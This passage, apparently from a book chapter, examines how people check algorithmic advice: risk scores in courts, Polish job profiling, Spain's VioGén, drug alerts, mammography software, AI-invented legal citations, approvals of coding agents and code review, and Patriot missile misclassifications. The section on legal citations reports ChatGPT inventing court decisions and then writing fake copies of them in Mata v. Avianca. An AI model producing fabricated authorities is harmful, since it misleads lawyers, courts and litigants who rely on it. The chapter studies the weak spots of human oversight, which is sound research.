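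Dozens of US jurisdictions use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a pretrial tool. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes its inputs as the defendant's age and eight facts about her criminal history. The PSA rates the risk of a missed court date and of a new arrest from 1 to 6, and adds a yes-or-no flag for violence. Each jurisdiction has its own rules for turning these scores into a recommendation on release, bail and monitoring, so the same scores can lead to different advice in two places.

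A score of this kind describes a group. A score of 20% is accurate if 20 in 100 people with a given record are arrested again, even though it can't identify which 20. The recommendation can still be wrong about a person, as when it leads a judge to jail someone who would have turned up for trial.

The scores are advisory because a judge has to decide the individual case and give reasons, and because sentencing has purposes, such as punishment, that a forecast doesn't address. The EU's AI Act lists many such tools as high-risk. *Judging Risk*, a study of sentencing in Virginia, notes that American criminal justice, by contrast, has no detailed regulations on what the tools may contain, who reviews them or how courts should check them. Much of the law therefore comes from individual cases.

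### *State v. Loomis*

The best-known case is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that rates the risk of reoffending from one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three of its scales.

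The report included a warning that the scores "are not intended to determine the severity of the sentence". The prosecutor still asked the judge to use them in sentencing. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community", although a score based on group data cannot show that about a particular person. He ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk tools, and imposed six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

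Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the score because its manufacturer, Northpointe, kept the formula as a trade secret, that the score reflected a group and not him, and that it took his sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use a score. They may consider it when deciding whether to divert a low-risk person from prison, whether supervision in the community would be safe, and what conditions to set. They may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it can't be the determining factor in whether supervision would be safe. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. The permission to divert people is hard to reconcile with the ban, since diverting someone is a decision about whether he goes to prison.

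Any sentencing report with a COMPAS score must now carry written warnings:

- Northpointe has kept secret how the program weighs its factors.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have questioned whether the program disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- The program compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population.
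- Northpointe developed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately to stress that a judge may consider a score but may not rely on it. The distinction is reasonable in law but hard to verify. The sentencing judge said afterwards that he would have given the same sentence without COMPAS, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court concluded that he had given it "little or no weight". He may have been right, but he could also have been mistaken, as the pilots in Mosier's simulator were about what they had seen.

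The law professor Christopher Slobogin doubted that the warnings would work. He told ProPublica, in a report carried in Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, that a high score makes a minimum sentence much less likely, all else being equal. A judge can learn from a warning that the score may be wrong, but not whether it is wrong about a particular defendant.

The court also cited guidance from Wisconsin's corrections department, which expects staff to disagree with a score in about 10% of cases. This gives supervisors a rough idea of how many overrides to expect, but which cases staff override matters much more.

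### The outcomes nobody sees

To measure f, the follow rate on wrong advice, researchers have to know which advice was wrong. They knew this in the diagnostic experiments, but in court they often can't, because when a judge detains a defendant, no one can see what the defendant would have done if released.

Suppose a tool recommends detaining 100 people, 60 of whom would stay out of trouble if released. The judge releases 30 of the 100, and 24 of those stay out of trouble. The records contain 24 wrong recommendations, all of which she rejected, so f appears to be zero. But 36 of the 70 people she detained would also have stayed out of trouble, which nobody can observe because they were never released. The true f is 36 out of 60, or 0.6.

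Wrong advice to release can also go undetected. If the judge follows it, the new offence shows up in police records, but if she detains the person, nobody learns that an offence would have happened. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Comparing the records of released and detained people doesn't solve it, because judges chose who went into each group.

Researchers avoid this problem by studying decisions that differed for reasons unrelated to the defendant, such as a new law, a cut-off in the score, the random assignment of cases to judges, or an experiment.

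### A change of law in Kentucky

In June 2011, Kentucky made the risk score a mandatory part of the bail decision. Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* compared bail decisions before and after the law in more than a million criminal cases. According to The Intercept's (2020) summary of her results, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months, with the largest increase among those with low or moderate scores. By early 2016, more than half of the increase had disappeared. Stevenson said that judges "were going back to their prior ways."

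Actual releases rose by much less than 13 points, because many people were already getting out by paying bail. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the score from the effects of anything else that changed at the same time, although we would expect a slow return to old habits if judges had caused the first change.

Kentucky's judges relied on the risk scores less over time, contrary to the worry from laboratory research that operators will check a tool less as they get used to it. The judges may have learned to distrust advice to release because the feedback they get is biased. A judge hears when someone she released goes on to hurt someone, but never hears when she jailed someone unnecessarily. This explanation is conjecture.

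Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separated the effect of the score from that of the recommendation. Until June 2011, Kentucky's judges saw scores without recommendations. After that, as Plausibly Exogenous' *Algorithmic Help* (2023) explains, they also got a recommendation, but only for scores below a cut-off. The tool rated scores of 6 to 13 as moderate risk and 14 to 24 as high. A defendant with 13 points is much like one with 14, but from June 2011 the tool recommended leniency only for the first. If judges became more lenient at that point towards defendants with 13 points than towards those with 14, the recommendation is the likely cause.

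The recommendation raised the share of lenient decisions in these borderline cases by 30% to 40%. For example, if judges had been lenient in 40 such cases out of 100, they would now be lenient in 52 to 56. The recommendation gave them no new information about the defendant. Albright suggests that it reduced the consequences of mistakes for judges, because a judge whose decision goes badly can point out that she followed the tool's advice. An operator can therefore follow advice because it protects her, even if she is no more convinced that it is right.

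### Different departures for different defendants

Kentucky's tool gave the same score to Black and white defendants with the same answers, but Albright found in an earlier paper, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), that judges overrode the lenient default more often for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants. *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, a law journal article that draws on her work, calls for more research, better training of judges and perhaps a complete overhaul of the algorithm.

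An overhaul wouldn't fix this problem, because the difference arose in the human check. Stevenson, however, found no effect on racial gaps in detention once she allowed for regional differences in trends. Both results can be true, since Albright studied the bail decision and Stevenson studied who stayed in jail. But if a check corrects errors more often for one group than for another, f differs between the groups, and an average would hide the worse value.

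### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia introduced risk scores into felony sentencing partly to send fewer people to prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied what happened when judges started receiving them. Judges began giving longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but the changes cancelled out. The number of people in prison didn't fall, despite explicit instructions that it should, and there was no detectable gain in public safety. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time, as in Kentucky.

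The judges tended to override the advice by being lenient towards young defendants, who get high scores because they are among the most likely to reoffend. These overrides are mistakes if the purpose of sentencing is to prevent crime, but correct if a 19-year-old deserves a lighter sentence because he is less to blame than a man of 40, which the score doesn't measure. Stevenson and Doleac read the pattern as a sign that judges had aims other than the one the tool was designed for.

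Overrides at sentencing are harder to grade than overrides at bail hearings. A bail judge may generally consider only the risk that the defendant will miss court or offend, which is what the tool estimates, whereas a sentencing judge may lawfully disagree with an accurate score.

Stevenson and Doleac's (2018) brief on both states reported "tremendous variation" in how judges used the tools, and the survey in *Judging Risk* found their attitudes quite divided. A defendant gets one judge, so a state's average follow rate is a poor guide to how well any particular score was checked.

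### Two randomised trials

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, came closer to a laboratory experiment. Over 30 months between 2017 and 2019, court staff numbered cases in order of arrival, and the number determined whether the judge saw the PSA score. Judges always had the police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the defence lawyer about the defendant's job and family. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), they could accept, modify or ignore the PSA's recommendation.

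Random assignment solves part of the problem of missing outcomes. In a hypothetical trial, judges see the score for only one of two otherwise similar groups of 1,000 defendants. Without the score, they release 600 people, and police rearrest 125 of them. With it, they release 650, and police rearrest 130. The score has led to 45 more correct releases and 5 more mistaken ones. This comparison doesn't require guessing what any detained person would have done, provided that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision.

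In Dane County, the PSA made little overall difference to judges' decisions or to what defendants did afterwards. A later analysis of the trial, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), found that the recommendations didn't make judges' bail decisions more accurate, and that following the PSA automatically would have been less accurate than leaving the decisions to judges.

Judges in such trials see the score in only some cases, which may change how they respond to it. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the Dane County data to simulate judges with different patterns of response, and studied how these patterns could change the measured effect. A county that gives every judge the score in every case may therefore get a different result from the trial's.

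The Utah trial in *Triage Score* is larger, with 9,855 first arrests in four counties. The researchers randomised by defendant. Judges decided from paper files, with no hearing, so defendants could not know whether the judge had seen a score. The tool produced a recommendation in every case, but judges saw it in only about half. The other cases give a baseline for how often judges agree with the tool without seeing its recommendation.

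| What the PSA recommended | What the judge did | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release without cash bail | Imposed cash bail | 80% | 72% |
| Something stricter | Released without cash bail | 15% | 16% |

These percentages are shares of the cases with each recommendation, calculated from the counts that Imai and colleagues report. Judges were stricter than the tool even without its advice, and seeing the advice moved them a little towards release. When the tool recommended release, judges who saw the advice rejected it 72% of the time, but this isn't evidence of independent checking, because judges who hadn't seen it made the same choice 80% of the time.

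When the tool recommended something stricter, judges who saw the advice followed it 84% of the time, and judges who never saw it made the same choice 85% of the time, so there is no sign that the first group deferred to the tool. An auditor who had only the 84% figure might still suspect rubber-stamping. The override rate is misleading in both rows, and measuring by how much requires the cases where judges didn't see the score.

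The trial doesn't settle whether judges were right to depart from the tool's advice. Where judges saw the score, 11.8% of the people they released in line with the advice were rearrested within two years, compared with 14.8% of those on whom they imposed cash bail against it. The judges may have noticed something in the police account that the tool's nine inputs left out. But cash bail can itself raise the rearrest rate, for example by keeping someone in jail until he loses his job. It can also lower the rate, because nobody in jail can be rearrested. The raw figures combine these effects.

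Imai and colleagues use this trial to criticise the scores. A risk score estimates what a person will do if released, but the judge needs to know whether bail would change that. Some people would stay out of trouble either way, some would offend either way, some would offend only if released, and some only if the judge imposed bail. A high score doesn't distinguish people who would offend either way from those who would offend only if released, and bail helps only with the latter. The worse one thinks it is to impose bail needlessly, the wider the range of assumptions under which judges did better with the PSA.

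### How good the overrides are

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) directly examined the quality of judges' overrides in bail decisions from one US city. Their method relies on courts assigning cases to judges more or less at random. If one judge releases 95 defendants in 100 and another releases 70 from a similar group, the lenient judge's results show roughly what the strict judge's detained defendants would have done. This let the researchers estimate how many defendants would have offended or missed court if the algorithm had chosen whom to release, and compare that with the judge's own results.

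Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most chose no better than at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. The better judges made more use of facts that the algorithm didn't have and were less likely to overreact to very striking events.

Random overrides are worse than none. If a judge overrides a random share r of a tool's recommendations, she follows a share 1 − r of the wrong ones and rejects a share r of the right ones. With q as the tool's error rate, the earlier formula for all wrong actions becomes:

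wrong decisions = q × (1 − r) + (1 − q) × r = q + r × (1 − 2q)

If the tool is right more than half the time, overriding it at random increases the expected number of errors. Suppose q is 20% and a judge overrides one recommendation in ten at random. Wrong decisions then rise from 20% to 26%, even though her f of 0.9 looks slightly better than blind acceptance.

The next table gives four imaginary judges the same 100 recommendations, 15 of which are wrong.

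| Judge | Overrides | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | f | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 15 |
| Overrides often and well | 20 | 12 | 8 | 0.20 | 11 |
| Overrides often and at random | 20 | 3 | 17 | 0.80 | 29 |
| Overrides rarely and well | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.73 | 11 |

The two judges with 20 overrides would look identical in an audit that counted disagreements, though one makes nearly three times as many wrong decisions as the other. The judge with four overrides would look almost passive but does as well as the best judge.

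How often operators reject a tool's recommendations is therefore weak evidence for or against giving advisory software a lower risk rating. If judges reject 30% of recommendations, that doesn't by itself justify the lower rating, and a rate of 3% doesn't rule it out. The rating authority needs to know what share of the wrong recommendations judges reject, and how many good ones they reject too. In courts, measuring this takes a trial with hidden scores or a method like that of Angelova and colleagues, and most courts have neither.

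### What else moves a judge

Elections seem to change how judges use advice. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that judges facing a competitive partisan election were much more likely, just before the vote, to follow a recommendation to detain. Their release decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so the extra deference didn't noticeably improve safety. An agency would therefore get a different figure for f in the month before an election than in the month after.

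*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) drew on interviews with judges in four large criminal courts and found that, under pressure from heavy caseloads and public scrutiny, they cited scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. A judge who has already decided to detain someone and then cites the score isn't following advice, but the court file looks the same as if the score had persuaded her.

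This complicates the laboratory findings, in which people followed wrong advice between a quarter and four-fifths of the time. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research from several disciplines, concludes that the tools' effect on pretrial and sentencing decisions has been "modest or nonexistent". The Montreal AI Ethics Institute similarly criticizes much of the debate for assuming without evidence that decision-makers rely on the tools uncritically. Unlike the people in most experiments, judges have firm views about defendants before they see a score, know that their own name is on the decision, and have not been trained to regard the software as the expert.

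### The case for the scores and against them

Defenders of risk scores can argue that if most judges do no better than chance when they override the algorithm, courts would make fewer mistakes by following it more. Law360's *Risk Assessment Tools Are Not A Failed 'Minority Report'* argues that no one is an expert predictor and that good data, carefully analysed, is a better guide than intuition. It suggests that the real problem may be judges' deep reluctance to release people, which fits the Utah figures. The court in *Loomis* was also worried about judges deciding by intuition, and saw better information as a partial remedy.

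Some places have had better results than Kentucky. According to an opinion piece in The Hill, a pretrial tool contributed to a dramatic fall in detention in New Jersey, but detention rose in Lucas County, Ohio, after courts there adopted one.

Critics object that the scores can carry old injustices into new decisions. The *Loomis* opinion cites an analysis of 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, in which COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk far more often than white ones. Northpointe disputed the analysis. Most of these tools use past arrests as an input, so if police arrest people in one neighbourhood more often for the same behaviour, its residents get higher scores. A judge who sees only the score and the criminal record can't detect this distortion, because both contain it. In the earlier algebra, the resulting errors count towards c, the share of errors that the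 operator can't see.

The finding that most judges override the tools badly doesn't answer this objection. Angelova and colleagues judged decisions mainly by whether defendants missed court or offended again, and police decide whom to arrest for new offences. The finding also doesn't show that courts should let the software decide. In Dane County, following the tool automatically would have been less accurate than the judge's decisions. In the city that Angelova's team studied, replacing all the judges would also have removed the 10% who did better than the algorithm.

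## Records of everyday use: overrides, approvals and invented citations

Job centres, police forces, hospitals and software companies rarely know what would have happened if an operator had decided differently, but they often log which recommendations she accepted. An acceptance rate is not f, but it does limit f if someone also knows the software's error rate, q. Suppose operators reject a share o of all recommendations. At best, every rejected recommendation was wrong, so:

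f ≥ 1 − o / q

If operators reject 2% of recommendations and 10% are wrong, they follow at least 80% of the wrong ones. If only 2% are wrong, they could be following anywhere from none to all of the wrong ones.

### Job centres in Poland

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a program to sort every unemployed person into one of three "profiles". *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, describes how it worked. The computer took eight answers to a 24-item questionnaire from existing records, and a counsellor filled in the rest by interviewing the person. Each answer scored between 0 and 8 points. People with more than 22 points went into the second profile, which offered the most help, including training and subsidised jobs. Those with more than 59 went into the third, where they got almost no help. That may have affected 300,000 to 400,000 people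 a year.

Counsellors could change the result. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by the same two sociologists, cites a 2015 ministry letter saying that 0.58% of profiles were changed, although nearly half of the counsellors had changed at least one. If 5% of the profiles were wrong, counsellors left at least 88% of the wrong ones unchanged (f ≥ 0.88).

Trust in the program doesn't seem to explain this. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an account by a group that monitors automated decisions, 44% of local job centres told the government that profiling was useless in their daily work. Counsellors mostly lacked time to consider each result; in December 2014 the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes. They also feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a change. They had to justify every change in writing, and the software warned them that changes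 were recorded. *How Context Matters*, a study of how staff oversaw the Polish program, likewise finds that policy, organisation, professional norms and technology all shape oversight, and criticises earlier research for concentrating on cognitive limits.

But the log doesn't capture all of the counsellors' influence, because they could also decide what to enter. The list of 22 obstacles to finding work didn't include homelessness. One counsellor ticked "too much competition" for homeless people, and another approach was to get the person into the third profile whatever the automatic score. The log would record that the counsellor accepted the program's result, although she had arranged it herself. So the 0.58% understates how often staff departed from what the program would have recommended on straightforward answers.

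Nobody knows what share of the profiles was wrong. Civil servants wrote most of the questionnaire, and a statistician revised it slightly. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska note in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* that restricted access to such algorithms often leaves it unclear whether their makers applied the statistics correctly or used reliable data. Later employment records wouldn't show which profiles were wrong either, since someone in the third profile may have stayed unemployed because the job centre offered her nothing.

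Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. Women, for example, automatically got one extra point. In 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament should have set out in law which data the system could use, and the government then abolished the system. The tribunal's objection would have applied even if counsellors had checked every profile perfectly.

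### Police risk scores in Spain

Spanish police use a program called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who reports violence by a partner or former partner will suffer it again. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, the score determines the protection she gets, from occasional discreet checks to an alarm button. Officers can raise the score, but a 2014 study found that they kept it in 95% of cases. Officials gave the same figure in a 2024 New York Times investigation, republished by The Star as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her*. Either officers' behaviour had hardly changed or people were still repeating the old figure.

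VioGén's errors are easier to see than those of the Polish program, because some women report further violence. Spain's Interior Ministry says that about 8% of women whom the program scored at negligible risk, and 14% of those at low risk, reported being harmed again. Suppose all those scores were wrong and officers raised 5% of the scores at each level. Then f was at least 0.38 for negligible scores and 0.64 for low ones, even if officers raised only wrong scores. The real error rates could be higher, because some women don't report a second attack, and extra protection may have prevented others.

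That calculation counts a score as wrong whenever harm follows, a strict standard for a tool that estimates risks for groups. It also assumes that officers in those cases had useful evidence that the program lacked. If they had none, the errors belong to c, the share that the operator cannot detect.

The Star also reports that partners or former partners have killed at least 247 women since 2007 after VioGén assessed them. In a judicial review of 98 of these killings, 55 of the victims (56%) had negligible or low scores. This doesn't give the program's error rate, because the review covered only women who were killed. If 80% of all women assessed had negligible or low scores, the 56% among victims would mean that the program separated higher from lower risk. If only half did, the program would be no better than chance at predicting killings.

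Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an outside audit by a Spanish foundation, argues that officers who keep the score in 95% of cases are in effect leaving the decision to an algorithm. An account of the audit in the AI Incident Database adds that officers raise the score less often when they feel overworked, which fits the Polish evidence. It also acknowledges that the sample of victims and lawyers was not representative. Eticas had offered the ministry a free, confidential internal audit since 2018, but the ministry did not accept. The police files that could show which scores officers should have raised therefore remain inside the ministry.

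### Drug alerts and marks on mammograms

Hospital staff ignore advice far more often than Spanish police do. Prescribing software may warn a doctor about an allergy, a duplicate drug or a dose too high for the patient's kidneys. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of such alerts.

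In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (2014), Nanji and colleagues checked whether doctors' overrides were justified. Doctors overrode 53% of about 157,000 alerts, and reviewers judged about 53% of the overrides appropriate. So of every 100 alerts, doctors rightly overrode about 28, wrongly overrode 25 and accepted 47. Even if all 47 accepted alerts were sound, doctors overrode about a third of the sound alerts.

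The override rate was 77% for allergy alerts and 78% for kidney-function alerts, but reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12% of the kidney ones. An allergy alert may come up because a patient once had an upset stomach from a drug that she has since taken safely, and her doctor can dismiss it in a second. A doctor who has dismissed several of those may dismiss a kidney alert just as quickly. A manager who saw only the override rates could not tell that there should be fewer allergy alerts and that doctors should pay more attention to the kidney ones.

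The 25 wrongly dismissed alerts are cases of under-reliance. Software can also harm patients when doctors act on its false alarms, as happened in American breast screening. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton and colleagues, 2007) followed 43 centres, seven of which adopted software that marks suspicious places on the image. At those seven, the share of healthy women whom radiologists correctly cleared fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies rose by nearly 20%. Cancers found per 1,000 screenings rose only from 4.15 to 4.20.

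For 10,000 women screened, that means roughly 300 more healthy women called back and perhaps one more cancer found, a gain that could easily be due to chance. The software's marks on healthy tissue were wrong advice, but Fenton and colleagues didn't record how many marks radiologists acted on, so f is unknown.

Lehman and colleagues (2015) examined more than 600,000 later mammograms in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* and found no improvement on any measure when radiologists used the software. Among radiologists who worked both with and without it, detection was worse with it. This result from everyday practice supports Alberdi's laboratory finding that readers miss more of the cancers that the software leaves unmarked, although the women screened with and without the software may have differed.

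Newer software does better. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, with detection results published in 2025, screening with AI found 29% more cancers without a significant rise in false alarms. That weakens any argument that computer advice is bad for screening. The trial is less informative about f, because the software also decided whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram.

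### Citations to cases that don't exist

When lawyers use chatbots, wrong advice can end up in public court files. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, usually citations to cases that don't exist. It held 116 cases in May 2025 (Willison, 2025) and 690 by mid-December (eDiscovery Today, *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot*, 2025). Charlotin listed 1,455 on 17 May 2026, and Vaquill, a legal technology company, reports 2,184 on 10 October, 1,492 of them in the United States.

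The list grew by about three cases a day in the second half of 2025 and by about five a day from December to October. Growth sped up and then levelled off. The levelling off could mean that lawyers have become more careful as more people use chatbots, or that courts no longer write about every fake citation. eDiscovery Today doubted that the growth came simply from people getting better at identifying cases, because a better search should also have found many more from 2023 and 2024.

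The best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, shows that a check can fail even when someone asks for it. In 2023 two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited at least six decisions invented by ChatGPT. When the court and the opposing side questioned the citations, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions. ChatGPT had also written the copies, so they were not independent evidence that the cases existed. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, and put more emphasis on their bad faith after the problem came to light than on the original mistake.

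Many people in the database have no legal training. Willison quotes Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, who found that people representing themselves account for most of the American cases. They may not know how to look up a decision or have access to a legal database, so a high f among them is weak evidence about lawyers.

Judges are supposed to catch these errors, but some have made them too. In July 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders after lawyers pointed out serious mistakes, including misquotations. In letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published in October, Neals wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT, and Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool. Both explained that a draft had gone out before their usual review. That review might well have caught the errors.

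These cases can't be used to calculate f because they include only errors that someone caught after filing. Suppose two groups of lawyers each file ten invented citations, and judges discover five from each group. In the first group, chatbots had produced 1,000 invented citations and the lawyers had deleted 990, so f is 0.01. In the second, chatbots had produced 20 and the lawyers had deleted 10, so f is 0.5. Both groups add five cases to the database. Charlotin states that he doesn't track all fake citations or all AI use in court filings, and no one else knows either total.

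For q, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still cites the error rates that Magesh's team measured for specialist legal tools. But those rates cover every kind of error, while the database mostly records invented cases. If a brief cites a real decision that doesn't support its argument, a busy judge may just find the argument weak, so the database probably misses most errors of that kind.

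### Approving what coding agents do

Coding agents are language models that write and run code by themselves, and many ask the programmer for approval before running a command or changing a file. *Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Anthropic's agent approve 93% of these requests. If 10% of requests were mistakes, users must have approved at least three in ten of them, so f would be at least 0.3. If 1% were mistakes, users could have rejected them all, so the approval rate would set no limit on f. Anthropic didn't report how many of the approved requests were mistakes.

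Programmers usually make another check later, when they submit their work as a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can review before merging it into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The number roughly doubled in ten months, by which time AI had written about 90% of the pull requests.

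| Measure | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The number of pull requests tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Based on the averages in the table, the number of pull requests each developer produced that got no written comment from a reviewer rose from about 13 a month to about 35.

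An approval without comment may follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong. After merging, the share of pull requests that undid earlier work (reverts) fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They also call the merge rate essentially flat, although the unmerged share rose from 9% to 15%. Reviewers may have rejected more pull requests, or some may still have been pending.

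Reverts, like the citation database, record only errors that someone noticed. A security hole that nobody has exploited produces no revert. As people read less of the code, they may notice fewer problems, which would keep the revert rate low even if more bad code got through. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and long-term maintenance costs. The company was also an unusually favourable place for AI, with unlimited tool budgets and many new projects.

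Evidence from other projects is mixed:

- In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI. The rate for those with traces of AI was typically 8.1 points lower, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor. For developers who run fleets of agents it fell below 30%, or to 40% among projects active throughout.
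- *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, most pull requests written by people with AI closed without an explicit review. Contributors who didn't own the code got theirs through faster and with less scrutiny than core members.
- *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found almost no merging without review in the median project. Where projects did skip reviews, they skipped them for 69% of agents' test changes but 25% of their bug fixes.
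- In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), agents' pull requests merged faster than people's, but those from four of the five agents drew more comments.

Part of the disagreement comes from how pull requests are counted, since a few very busy projects can dominate the total without affecting the median project. The difference between tests and bug fixes also suggests that some teams save their attention for the changes they consider risky. This is sensible, but they may misjudge the risk, because a faulty test can let a faulty program through.

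Neither these studies nor the controlled experiments with programmers give the share of wrong changes that reviewers approved, so there is still no good estimate of f for code.

### What logs add to experiments

The records cover hundreds of thousands of decisions, enough to find differences that a trial with 40 doctors would miss, such as the one between allergy and kidney alerts. These decisions also have real consequences. Students in a simulator may follow a wrong prompt because nothing bad will happen, but that can't explain why lawyers cite invented cases in court, when doing so could lose them money and damage their reputations.

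Logs can also show how people's behaviour changes over years. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that new users of its coding agent let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble. This may be a better use of attention, but it doesn't protect against a harmful command that finishes before the user notices it. Kentucky's judges, by contrast, relied less on their scores over time, so habit doesn't always increase deference.

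Records usually don't show how many accepted recommendations were wrong, but an organisation could estimate this by rechecking a random sample. Suppose a job centre handles 10,000 cases and staff change 58 results, 50 of them rightly. Independent counsellors then interview a random 500 of the people whose results staff accepted, without seeing the program's answer, and find 50 wrong results. That suggests about 994 of the 9,942 accepted results were wrong, so f, the share of wrong results that staff accepted, is roughly 994 out of 1,044, or 0.95. At Poland's average of 5.2 minutes, the 500 extra interviews would take about 43 hours, though interviews that short would probably repeat the original mistakes.

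## Military targeting aids: inquiries, press investigations and experiments

After a mistaken shootdown, investigators can often work out what the operator was looking at when she accepted a wrong result, because warships and missile batteries store their data and crews have to give statements. Office logs rarely include this information.

### Two Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is an American air defence system. Its radar detects an object, its computer classifies the object as an aircraft or a type of missile, and a small crew watches the result. Hawley, who has more than 35 years of experience as an Army psychologist, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, so the software is advisory. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so the software is commanding.

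In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile crew shot down a British Tornado jet that was descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, a symbol on the crew's screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. They sent a signal asking the object to identify itself as friendly and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

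The inquiry blamed the computer's broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which covered models from all over the world and so could fit a descending jet. It also blamed the Army's training, which taught crews to fire early and trust the system, although the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited. Two other causes were missing communications equipment and a faulty transponder. The battery's equipment was still on its way from the United States, which left its crew with a poor picture of the airspace. The Tornado's transponder, the device that answers identification signals, had a fault that the jet's crew didn't know about. US Central Command, which ran the war, put more weight on the transponder. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), it found that the battery's crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent.

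The Patriot crew checked the computer's classification before firing. But the computer had already treated the missing reply as a sign of a hostile missile, so repeating the check could only confirm the mistake. The crew needed information from another source, such as a headquarters that knew a Tornado was due.

After this accident, commanders put launchers on standby, which let batteries stay in automatic mode without being able to fire. On 2 April, a battery reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist, an error Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference. An officer at the battalion's command post told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare, and either didn't know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. A launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The missile searched for its target, found a US Navy F/A-18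 instead, and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Central Command's account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), differs on an important point: the command centre ordered the launch. According to the same account, two batteries and the command centre had each mistaken the jet for a missile, and their matching reports made all of them more confident in the error.

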